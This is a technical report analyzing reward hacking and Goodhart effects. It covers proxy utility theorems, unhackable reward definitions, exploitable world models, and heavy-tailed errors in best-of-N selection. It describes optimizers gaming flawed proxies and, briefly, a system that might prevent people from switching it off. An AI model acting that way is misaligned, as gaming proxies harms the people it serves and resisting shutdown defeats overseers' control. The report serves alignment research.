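A proxy that covers every attribute people care about can still do harm if it weighs them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) build on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and consider proxies that increase strictly with every such attribute but may trade them off at different rates than people do. They assume that the attributes' feasible values are bounded. An optimizer of such a proxy always ends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that some proxy of this kind reduces utility to η or below, whatever optimizer is used, if and only if the frontier contains a state with utility η or below.

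In the recommender example with floors of zero, the worst state on the frontier gives everything to one attribute and has a utility of 10. A proxy that covers all four attributes can therefore reduce utility to 10, but no lower. Even a less extreme weighting can make such a proxy worse than one that omits attributes. For example, a proxy that sums all four attributes but gives advertising revenue ten times the weight of the others leads to a utility of 12.8, compared with 14.1 for the proxy that omits two.

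Cross and colleagues' result is a possibility claim rather than a guarantee like Theorem 2. They note that they have not shown how likely training is to produce such a badly weighted proxy.

### What helps, and what it requires of the optimizer

Marklund and colleagues say it is unclear whether designers could easily avoid the scenarios that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, and they approach the problem by asking how much information a designer must supply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer several remedies. For these, they keep the compactness assumption and also assume that utility is concave (it has diminishing returns) and cost is convex (it has increasing marginal cost).

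The simplest case is an optimizer that leaves every neglected attribute at its starting value. The designer's proxy is then the true utility function with the neglected attributes fixed at those values. By Proposition 2, the proxy and utility are equal at every state this optimizer can reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the recommender example that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), the optimizer raises revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each and stops, for a utility of 19.5. It does not find the best state, but it avoids the fall in utility to 14.1.

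This remedy requires an optimizer that can hold many things constant without being told what they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard and point to research on AI systems that limit their overall impact on the world. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that holding things constant can be undesirable. If a tree is growing nearby and the proxy does not include its height, the system would have to keep cutting it back, so the remedy works only where nothing changes except through the optimizer.

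The other remedies let the person intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the person sees what has happened so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimizer off. This alone does not guarantee a gain, because an optimizer could raise a covered attribute by 0.01 and lower a neglected one by 100 before the person's first chance to react. By Proposition 3, the most the person can guarantee against every possible optimizer is zero gain, by switching it off at once.

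To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimizer is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. More exactly, it never chooses a state if another feasible state has at least as high a proxy value, moves no attribute further from its starting value, and moves at least one attribute less far. An efficient optimizer may still reduce a neglected attribute, but only when doing so makes a higher proxy value possible.

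Theorem 3 implies that the person should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state. If these are strictly higher than the sensitivities of all the neglected attributes, any efficient move near that state that raises the proxy also raises utility. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At (2, 2, 6, 6), revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.25, while diversity and well-being have about 0.08. For each unit of resource moved from diversity to revenue, utility therefore falls by about 0.08 from the loss of diversity and rises by about 0.25 from the added revenue. The guarantee holds only near the starting state because the sensitivities change as the state does, so the designers chose the right proxy for that state but were wrong to keep using it.

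Proposition 4 extends this to a sequence of steps. At each interval, the person puts the most sensitive attributes into the proxy. If the optimizer is efficient and moves slowly enough that the state cannot leave the safe neighbourhood before the next interval, utility keeps improving. This guarantee fails when the most sensitive attributes tie. Suppose the proxy can cover two attributes and the state is (4, 4, 4, 7.21), with a utility of 19.2. Three attributes then share the highest sensitivity, and an optimizer given any two of them might take resources from the third.

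Proposition 5 combines the two approaches. In each round, the person puts the currently most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the optimizer holds the others fixed. Repeating this converges to the best feasible state. From (4, 4, 4, 7.21), for example, the first round changes one 4 and the 7.21 to 5.83 each. The next two rounds each change a 4 and a 5.83 to 5 each. Utility rises from 19.2 to 19.7, then 19.8, then 20, the maximum.

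| Result | What it guarantees | What the optimizer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 2 | Any proxy gain is an equal utility gain | Leave neglected attributes unchanged |
| Proposition 3 | Zero gain, by switching off at once | Obey the switch |
| Theorem 3 and Proposition 4 | Improvement until the most sensitive attributes tie | Be efficient, move slowly and accept new proxies |
| Proposition 5 | Convergence to the best state | Leave neglected attributes unchanged and accept new proxies |

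These remedies also require the person to calculate sensitivities, which means knowing how utility responds to each attribute and how the attributes compete for resources. The reviewer with the tree example pointed out that someone who knew the true utility function could use it as the proxy. Neth adds that different attributes enter the proxy in different states, so the person must be able to measure every attribute, including those left out at first because they were hard to measure.

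This objection is strong but incomplete. Knowing which of two attributes currently deserves more resources is easier than knowing the whole utility function. A head teacher, for example, may see that pupils need more reading and fewer tests without being able to define a good education. The remedies also show that the harm in Theorem 2 comes from keeping one incomplete proxy fixed. A proxy that covers only two attributes at a time can still lead to the best state if someone keeps revising it well.

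Neth suggests a less demanding rule: optimize the best available proxy and stop when things start to get worse. The person then only has to know whether utility is rising or falling. The rule doesn't lead to the best state, and it may not produce any gain, since utility can fall from the start. Delayed effects make it harder to apply. If a recommender's effects on a community take a year to appear, the designers may see revenue rise for months before they have any reason to stop, and even then they would have to show that the recommender caused the decline. The rule also assumes that the system won't prevent people from switching it off, as do Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedies.

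## When can a proxy reward never be hacked?

A designer who cannot count on revising the proxy or stopping the optimizer in time would want a proxy that is safe however the optimizer behaves. Skalse and colleagues ask when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward function *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return. Such a change may still leave the true return the same.

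The theorems on unhackable reward functions make no assumption about which policies training passes through, because researchers understand deep reinforcement learning poorly and its results vary from run to run. Unlike those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they also assume nothing about what people value or which resources are scarce.

### A cleaning robot

The paper's opening example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. It has eight policies, from cleaning nothing to cleaning everything, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. If the owner values each room at 1, the true reward is [1, 1, 1].

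If the owner forgets to mention the kitchen, the proxy is [1, 1, 0], and it is unhackable. A policy with a higher proxy return than another must clean more of the two rooms that the proxy covers. The other policy can compensate by cleaning the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth only 1, so that policy can at most tie on true return.

If the owner mentions only the attic, the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. This proxy is hackable because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but a lower true return (1 versus 2).

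The owner could instead mention every room but give them all the same reward. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, although together they are worth only 2.5.

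Skalse and colleagues suggest the intuition that leaving out details is safe if all of them together matter less than any one detail that remains, but this is only a rough guide. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 0.9, and the proxy changes only the kitchen's value, to 0. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. Yet cleaning only the bedroom has a proxy return of 1.5, compared with 1 for cleaning the attic and kitchen, while its true return is lower, at 1.5 compared with 1.9. For this robot, the only general test is to check whether the true reward and the proxy rank any two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

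Both of the safe proxies above become hackable if the robot may act at random. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen every day to cleaning only the attic on a random half of days raises the average proxy return from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the average true return from 1 to 0.5.

### Why random choices rule out safe proxies

To see why in a smaller example, suppose an AI system answers one question, and its answer can be useless (a), adequate (b) or excellent (c). The true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The proxy is a pass/fail grade that gives 0 to a useless answer and 1 to the other two.

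| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 0 |
| Always b | 1 | 1 |
| Always c | 3 | 1 |
| c 60% of the time, a 40% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Among the first three policies, the proxy ties b with c and does not reverse the order of any pair, so it is a simplification of the true reward. But the policy in the last row has a higher true return than "always b" and a lower proxy return.

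Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues implies that almost every proxy can be hacked. A set of policies contains an *open set* if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. On any such set, including the set of all policies, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable with respect to each other must be equivalent. A trivial proxy is also unhackable, but it is useless because it doesn't favor any policy over another.

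The theorem is easiest to prove when policies can depend on what has happened so far. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are both non-trivial and the pair is unhackable.

1. Some policy has the highest return under both functions. Otherwise, let x be a policy with the highest true return and y a policy with the highest proxy return. Then x has a higher true return than y and a lower proxy return, so the functions are hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy has the lowest return under both.
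2. Mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin once at the start. With probability λ, follow the best policy throughout, and otherwise follow the worst. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise in a straight line from their lowest to their highest values.
3. Take any other policy π. Exactly one value of λ gives the mixture the same true return as π. Call it α. Exactly one value gives it the same proxy return as π. Call that β.
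4. If α and β differ, a mixture with λ halfway between them has a higher return than π under one function and a lower return under the other, so the functions are hackable. Therefore α = β for every policy.
5. Each function then ranks policies by the same number, so the two are equivalent.

In the example, the best policy is "always c" and the worst is "always a". For "always b", β is 1, and α is 1/3 because choosing c a third of the time gives a true return of 1. Any mixture with λ strictly between 1/3 and 1, including the λ = 0.6 mixture in the table, therefore forms a reversed pair with "always b".

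This proof doesn't cover policies that depend only on the current state, because their actions cannot depend on the earlier coin toss. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway in which an agent can go left or right. If a single coin toss chooses between "always left" and "always right", the agent keeps going in one direction. Mixing the two policies' action probabilities instead makes it choose a direction afresh at every step, which leads to quite different visit counts.

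For these policies, the proof is geometric. A policy in the question example is a point in a triangle, with the probability of b as one coordinate and the probability of c as the other. The true return is p(b) + 3p(c), and the proxy return is p(b) + p(c). Policies with the same true return lie on a line, and so do policies with the same proxy return, but the two kinds of line have different slopes. One line of each kind passes through every point inside the triangle, and together they divide the area around that point into four wedges. Compared with the policy at that point, policies in one wedge have a higher true return and a lower proxy return, and policies in the opposite wedge have a lower true return and a higher proxy return.

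For example, in any policy that sometimes gives each kind of answer, moving two percentage points of probability from b, one to a and one to c, raises the true return by 0.01 and lowers the proxy return by 0.01. The opposite move raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The wedges disappear only if the two sets of lines coincide, in which case policies have equal returns under one function exactly when they do under the other. If the same side of each line is also better under both functions, the functions are equivalent.

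With several states, the proof needs two further steps. It must work with visit counts, because the return is linear in them but not in the action probabilities, and it must show that a small neighbourhood of policies corresponds to a small neighbourhood of visit counts. If a policy takes every action with some probability, it visits every state, and dividing the visit count of each action by the total for its state gives the policy's action probabilities. Different policies of this kind therefore have different visit counts. Since the policies and the visit counts both fill a space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, a standard theorem of topology then guarantees that neighbourhoods correspond.

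The remaining step extends the result from the neighbourhood to the whole set. Suppose two distant policies have the same true return. We can shrink the difference between their visit counts until a scaled-down pair fits inside the neighbourhood. Because return is linear in visit counts, the smaller pair also ties in true return. It therefore ties in proxy return, and so must the original pair. Since the two reward functions have the same ties and no reversals, they are equivalent.

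This argument depends on linearity. In a later summary of the paper *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse compares two functions of a single number x. The function tanh(x) always increases with x, while ReLU(x) is zero for negative x and equals x otherwise. ReLU ignores some distinctions that tanh makes but never reverses one, so maximizing ReLU can never lower tanh. Reward functions cannot have this relationship on a full neighbourhood of policies, because a linear function that is flat in some direction anywhere is flat in that direction everywhere.

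### Good policies and nearly deterministic policies

Corollary 2 shows that the theorem's conclusion holds even among good policies alone. This matters because a capable optimizer should not end up with a very low proxy return, so reversals among bad policies may not matter. For any ε above zero, unhackable and non-trivial rewards are still equivalent on the set of policies whose return falls short of the maximum by at most ε. The same is true, for any δ below 1, of policies that choose some action with probability at least δ in every state.

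The set of policies within ε of optimal and the set of nearly deterministic policies each contain an open set. If an optimal policy is changed to choose at random in a small enough share of cases, it stays within ε of optimal, and so does every policy close enough to it. The same change to a deterministic policy keeps it, and every policy close enough to it, nearly deterministic.

The pass mark illustrates both cases. "Always b" has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 1. A policy that gives c 95% of the time and a otherwise has a true return of 2.85 and a proxy return of 0.95. Both policies come within 0.1 of the highest proxy return, and both choose one kind of answer at least 95% of the time, but the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

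Skalse notes in the later summary that the theorem also covers the set of policies close enough to a given base policy. A KL penalty therefore does not make a proxy unhackable, though it may limit the damage.

### How rare safe proxies are, and how little that reveals about losses

In the question example, a reward function is a list of three numbers, or a point in three-dimensional space. The rewards equivalent to [0, 1, 3], such as [5, 7, 11], are those in which b exceeds a, and c exceeds a by exactly three times as much. These points form a half-plane, which has no volume and so has *measure zero*. If the numbers come from a measurement with any continuous random error, the chance of landing exactly on the half-plane is zero.

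With more states, the equivalent rewards form a set with |S| + 1 dimensions inside a space with |S| × |A| dimensions. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 11 dimensions out of 40. The set has measure zero in every environment except the smallest, which has one state and two actions. There, any proxy that gives the better action more reward is equivalent to the true reward, so half of all possible proxies are safe. This is why the hackable proxy in the report's first coding example had to reward masking a fault more than repairing it.

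A designer can still specify the true reward exactly. For example, if the goal is only to win a game of chess, a reward for winning is the true reward. But a network that learns its scores from human judgements will almost certainly differ from the true reward.

Hackability does not measure how much true reward is at stake. Suppose the proxy in the question example is [0, 1.01, 3], which differs from the true reward by 0.01 for one kind of answer. This proxy is hackable because "always b" has a higher proxy return than a policy that gives c 33.5% of the time and a otherwise (1.01 against 1.005), but a lower true return (1 against 1.005). But no two policies that it ranks in the wrong order differ by more than 0.01 in true return, and the policy with the highest proxy return, "always c", also has the highest true return. Under the pass mark, two policies ranked in the wrong order can differ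 by almost 2. For example, "always b" has a higher proxy return than a policy that gives c 99% of the time and a otherwise, but their true returns are 1 and 2.97.

The theorem puts these two proxies in the same category. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same criticism, that hackability alone does not determine whether optimizing the proxy produces a policy that does good or harm, let alone whether the harm is catastrophic. Limiting the loss requires further assumptions about how close the proxy is to the true reward.

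### Finite sets of policies

Theorem 1 does not apply to the cleaning robot because its eight policies form a finite set, which contains no open set. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues covers finite sets in which at least two policies have different visit counts. For any such set and any true reward, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. Returns change continuously along the way, so a strict ranking must become a tie before it reverses. The proof stops at the first new tie, where the proxy ties at least one pair that the true reward ranks strictly but reverses no pair. In the question example, the reward starts at [0, 1, 3] and the value for c is gradually lowered. The ranking of the three fixed answers stays the same until the value for c reaches 1, which gives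 the pass mark, [0, 1, 1].

The path must avoid trivial rewards, because a first tie among all policies at once would not help the proof. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap at this step, since the theorem fails if all the visit counts lie on a single line.

For example, the coding agent in the first table of this report has four policies whose visit counts all lie on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). A proxy that gives more reward for a repair than for a mask ranks the four policies as the true reward does. One that gives more for a mask reverses every ranking, and one that gives the same for both is trivial. So no proxy can satisfy Theorem 2 here. Any set of two policies has the same problem, because two points always lie on a line.

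A reward here is a pair of numbers, and it is trivial if the two numbers are equal. The trivial rewards form a line that divides the plane of possible rewards, so every path from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) must cross it. The original proof counted the trivial rewards as having one dimension fewer than they do. If at least three policies have visit counts that are not on one line, a path can go around the trivial rewards.

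*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds the condition that the visit counts must not be collinear, and calls the omission a minor oversight. That seems fair, because the full set of deterministic policies meets the condition in every environment except one with a single state and two actions.

The same gap affects Corollary 3, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does not discuss. The corollary states that the true reward has a non-trivial simplification on any finite set of at least two policies, no two of which have the same true return. With two policies, a simplification can only remove the distinction between them, which makes the proxy trivial. With the coding agent's four policies, a tie between any two means equal reward for repairs and masks, which ties all four. So Corollary 3 is false as stated, but the condition that fixes Theorem 2 also fixes it. If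 no two policies tie under the true reward and the visit counts are not on one line, the first tie on a path that avoids trivial rewards is a non-trivial simplification.

### When ties force other ties

If some policies already tie under the true reward, a simplification must keep those ties, which may make it impossible to add a new one. Theorem 3 gives the exact condition in terms of the differences in visit counts between policies with the same true return. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the number of independent directions among all these differences is at least two smaller than the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the visit counts.

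The original formula uses the number of independent visit-count vectors instead of that dimension. This number is always one too high, so the formula gives wrong answers, as it does for the pass mark [0, 1, 1]. The three fixed answers lie in a plane, which has two dimensions, and the tie between b and c uses up one direction. Because 1 is greater than 2 − 2, the pass mark should have no non-trivial simplification, and it has none, since any further tie would make all three rewards equal. The original formula counts three independent vectors, so it compares 1 with 3 − 2 and wrongly predicts that a simplification exists.

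Skalse and colleagues work through a small environment in which ties interact in less obvious ways. It has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent chooses its next state at each step. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. The four deterministic policies are to always go to state 0, always go to state 1, stay put, or switch at every step.

Four policies can have 24 strict orderings, but only 12 of them are possible under some reward function. The visit counts explain the restriction:

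| Policy | In 0, go to 0 | In 0, go to 1 | In 1, go to 0 | In 1, go to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows add up to 1.5 times the "stay" row plus 0.5 times the "switch" row, so the returns of the four policies satisfy the same equation under every reward function. For example, no reward function can rank both "always go to 0" and "always go to 1" above both of the other policies.

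The equation also limits which ties are possible. Suppose the true reward ranks the policies, from worst to best, as "always go to 0", "stay", "always go to 1", "switch". The designer can tie the worst two, for example by assigning rewards of 0, 3, 2 and 1 to the four columns of the table, which gives returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5. But the designer cannot tie only the middle two, because that would place the return of "always go to 0" halfway between their shared return and the return of "switch", moving the worst policy above both of them. If any three policies tie, the fourth must tie with them.

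One tie also forces others in the cleaning robot example. Suppose the owner does not care whether the robot cleans the attic, as long as it cleans the other two rooms. The reward for the attic must then be zero, so cleaning it cannot matter when the kitchen is dirty either. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, and this tie flattens the cube into a square.

On an infinite set of policies that contains no open set, a proxy may or may not be hackable. In the question example, suppose the system can either always give answer a or mix b and c in any proportion. The pass mark is a simplification on this set, because it ties all the mixtures and ranks them above a. If the system can instead either always give b or mix a and c in any proportion, the pass mark is hackable, because the set includes the reversed pair from the table. Skalse and colleagues leave the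 general case open.

Finite policy sets give a designer little practical help. In the later summary, Skalse explains that they allow unhackable proxies essentially because one can change a reward slightly without reversing how it ranks any two policies. Such a proxy is almost the same as the true reward on those policies, so a designer would already have to know the true reward closely to find it. Theorem 1 also applies again once a system can vary its action probabilities freely, even by a small amount.

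### Wrong models of the world

A correct reward function can still lead to the wrong policy if a system trains in an inaccurate *world model*, which is its approximation of the rule that gives the probability of each next state. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for arriving. The long road gets it there 70% of the time, and the short road 50% of the time because it often floods. If the world model underestimates flooding and gives the short road a 90% success rate, training will favour the short road even though it is worse.

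*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition rules *exploitable* if one policy is strictly better than another under the first rule and strictly worse under the second. This is the definition of a hackable pair of reward functions, applied to transition rules. The paper shows that, as with reward functions, any two transition rules that are non-trivial and not equivalent are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. The result also applies to near-optimal policies and to nearly deterministic ones.

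The geometric proof above does not carry over, because the return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares how the two returns change when the policy changes slightly. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so it has a well-defined direction of steepest increase at every policy that takes every action with positive probability. If the directions for the two returns differ, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. The paper proves that if the directions are the same at every policy in the neighbourhood, the two returns rank all policies in the same order. This argument does not depend on why the two returns differ, so it covers wrong rewards as well as wrong world models, and Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

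Transition rules do not behave like rewards when the set of policies is finite. Even when the collinearity condition holds, a safe but different transition rule may not exist. The paper constructs an environment with two states and three policies, one of which earns a reward at every step, one never, and one only in one of the states. Every transition rule ranks these policies in the same order.

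The paper also weakens the definition so that small reversals don't count. Two transition rules are *ε-exploitable* if some pair of policies has opposite orders under the two rules and the returns differ by more than ε under each. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two rules can give to the same event after the same state and action. Then the gap ε in a reversed pair cannot exceed

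h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), where h = 1/(1 − γ).

The number h is the *effective horizon*, the discounted number of steps, and it is also the highest possible return.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible return | Limit if δ = 0.001 | Limit if δ = 0.01 | Limit if δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.0 | 49.7 | 90.8 |

A 1% error in the transition probabilities is fairly harmless over about 10 steps, but over about 100 steps it allows reversals worth half the highest return. The limit is exact in the worst case, but the gap can be much smaller in typical cases. In one of the paper's three-state examples, the limit was 8.79 and the largest actual gap was 0.66.

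### What the definition leaves out

Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition is "arguably too strict". One reason is that it treats the two reward functions symmetrically, although designers worry mostly about policies with a high proxy return and a low true return. Policies with a low proxy return and a high true return are often harmless, since a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change. But such a policy does matter if it is simple, because training may find it early, leading designers to trust the proxy before further optimization lowers the true return.

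Requiring the proxy return to rise throughout training would not remove the symmetry, because every hackable pair of reward functions already has two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Separating harmless pairs from harmful ones would require knowing how likely training is to move between particular policies.

They suggest two ways to relax the definition. One is to ignore reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some ε, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later did for transition rules. The other is to count how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. In the question example, if we draw two policies at random, with every combination of probabilities equally likely, the pass mark reverses 22% of pairs and the proxy [0, 1.01, 3] reverses about 0.1%. Training does not draw policies at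 random, so neither figure is the probability of reward hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition used by Laidlaw and colleagues as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the base policy. Hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each kind of answer a third of the time, for a true return of 1.33. The proxy [0, 1, 0.9] has a correlation of 0.69 with the true reward on that policy, but optimizing it leads to "always b", which counts as hacking because its true return is only 1. Optimizing [0, 1.01, 3] leads to "always c", which is not hacking because its true return is 3.

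A reward function for one job, such as cleaning, does not describe everything else that people value. Skalse and colleagues point out that if such a reward is a proxy for those broader values, the two will invariably be hackable. They infer that reward functions must either capture broad human values or risk being hacked, and that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". These conclusions depend on their definition of hackability, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions given its limitations.

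The inference goes further than the theorem supports. The proxy [0, 1.01, 3] is hackable, but a system that optimizes it fully still reaches the best policy. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that rests on the proxy alone and holds for every possible path of training. Such a guarantee has to come from something else, such as a limit on the available policies or on the amount of optimization. Skalse and colleagues advise developers to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, and to check the policy itself before deploying it. This advice is more modest than the inference, and it stands even if their definition is too strict.

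## Does it matter how large the rare errors are?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem puts a proxy that is off by 0.01 for one kind of answer in the same category as a crude pass mark. Other theorems distinguish such proxies by how often they make very large errors. These theorems treat a candidate's proxy score as its true value plus an error, and describe how the true value changes as an optimizer selects for higher and higher scores. A candidate may be an answer from a language model, a job applicant or a trained model.

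If huge errors are rarer than high true values, strict selection mostly finds good candidates. If they are more common, it mostly finds errors.

### Weak, strong and infinite

El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the top-scoring share α of candidates and look at the correlation between proxy score and true value within that group. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, the correlation tends to zero as α shrinks. In the *strong* form, it becomes negative. In the *infinite* form, the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. They assume the error is independent of the true value in all but the infinite form.

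| True value | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The average true value rises without limit, while the correlation fades very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The average true value reaches a plateau, where the correlation is zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The average true value rises, then falls back towards 0.5, and the correlation becomes negative |
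| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The correlation tends to 1 |

Under a *power law*, the chance of exceeding x shrinks like 1/xᵏ for a fixed k. If k = 3, an error that exceeds a large x does so by x/2 on average. A candidate with a low true value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so it overshoots by more on average when it passes. Among the candidates that pass, the worst ones therefore tend to have the highest scores. An exponential error overshoots by the same average amount whatever the threshold, so a passing candidate's score is unrelated to its true value.

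The table below shows the power-law case with k = 3, a uniform true value, and an overall correlation of 0.99 between proxy and true value.

| Candidates kept | Average true value | Average with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 14% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Top 4% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.84 | 0.9995 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for errors of this kind, selecting a share smaller than about ε can be counterproductive, where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. A correlation of 0.99 corresponds to ε = 0.14, so selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their corresponding limit is exp(−1/(2ε²)), or about 2 in 10¹¹ at a correlation of 0.99.

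The rule is rough. In the example above, the correlation among the selected candidates becomes negative at about the top 10%, but their average true value keeps rising until about the top 4%. A few mediocre candidates with enormous errors can make the correlation negative even while discarding more of the low scorers still raises the average. A negative correlation within the selected group therefore does not show that the designer has selected too strictly.

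Their Theorem 1, on exponential errors, also contains a mistake: it uses 1 instead of 1/12 as the variance of a true value that is uniform between 0 and 1. Its formula therefore makes the error's standard deviation 12 times too large for the stated ε. For ε = 0.1, the printed formula puts the plateau at an average true value of 0.71, starting at the top 33%. With the correct variance, the plateau is at 0.97 and starts at the top 3%. The correction makes the proxy much more useful but doesn't change the theorem's qualitative conclusion. The same factor appears in the set-up of their Theorem 3, on power-law errors.

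Theorem 5 covers true values and errors that both follow power laws. According to the theorem, the correlation is negative whenever the error has the heavier tail, but the constant in the formula has the claimed sign only if the exponents differ by more than 1. For example, if the true value's tail shrinks like 1/x³·⁵ and the error's like 1/x³, the correlation among top scorers stays positive and their average true value keeps growing.

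*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for true values that have an upper limit. It studies *best-of-N* selection, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. If the probability of an error larger than x eventually falls like e^(−λx), then as N grows, the average true value of the winners approaches the original average reweighted by e^(λv), where v is the true value. For normal errors λ is infinite, so the average approaches the best possible value. For heavy-tailed errors λ is zero, so every value gets the same weight and the average approaches what it would be without selection. Suppose half of all answers are correct and the errors fall like e^(−2x). As N grows, the share of correct answers among the winners approaches e²/(1 + e²), or 88%, rather than 100%.

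El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of log-normal errors. Their numerical calculations suggested that the average true value rises, falls and then rises again, though they doubted the numbers. Log-normal errors are heavy-tailed, so the rule of Gui and colleagues implies that any second rise must eventually reverse.

In all of these cases, selection may not raise the average true value, but it never lowers it below the average of the whole pool. This is because the error is independent of the true value. A candidate with a higher true value needs a smaller error to reach any given score, so it always has at least as good a chance of selection. Selection can be worse than no selection only if the error depends on the true value.

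### Errors that depend on the true value

Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang gives an example in which the average true value falls to minus infinity as selection on the proxy tightens. The true value is never positive and can be arbitrarily low. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, so the proxy looks equally accurate everywhere. But the error's tail is slightly heavier where the true value is lower, and the highest scores come from wherever the tail is heaviest.

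This can happen even when the errors aren't heavy-tailed. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The proxy's errors are normally distributed with mean zero for both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones.

| Minimum score | Share of good answers among those that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
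| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.02% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general version, in which the error is normal but its spread depends on a true value with upper and lower limits. As selection gets stricter, the selected true value approaches whichever one has the largest spread. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) describes the same mechanism as a competition between the tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. As N grows, the selected answer tends to come from whichever group has more of the extreme scores, so incorrect answers can be selected even if their average score is lower.

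*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption for two specific cases. It also changes the definitions, so the same word can mean different things in the two papers. Here, the strong form means that the true value falls to its minimum, and the weak form means that it stays below some level short of its maximum. The paper adds a *benign* form, in which the correlation among top scorers tends to zero but the true value still reaches its maximum.

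In the first case, the true value and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The expected true value grows with m if the true value varies more than the error, so the law is benign. When the true value has variance a = 1 and the error has variance b = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.8 if their covariance is zero, 0.71 if it is 0.25 and 1 if it is −0.25. A negative covariance helps because a high score then requires a higher true value to offset the negative error.

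The quantity a + c is the covariance between the true value and the proxy, so in this model selection does harm only if the two are negatively correlated before selection begins. A modest sample of trustworthy judgements would be enough to detect that.

The second case has an exponential true value and a power-law error that tends to be larger when the true value is small. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates falls toward zero, its minimum. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², candidates that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001, compared with 1 for all candidates. If the chance is 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. The lighter tail gives the worse result here, so how the error depends on the true value can matter more than how heavy its tail is.

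Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence between the true value and the error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. Their proof covers only the jointly normal case. In the table above, the errors are normal within the good answers and within the bad ones, yet selection still ends up with almost only bad answers.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty may not limit how far the proxy rises when proxy scores are heavy-tailed. Their Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

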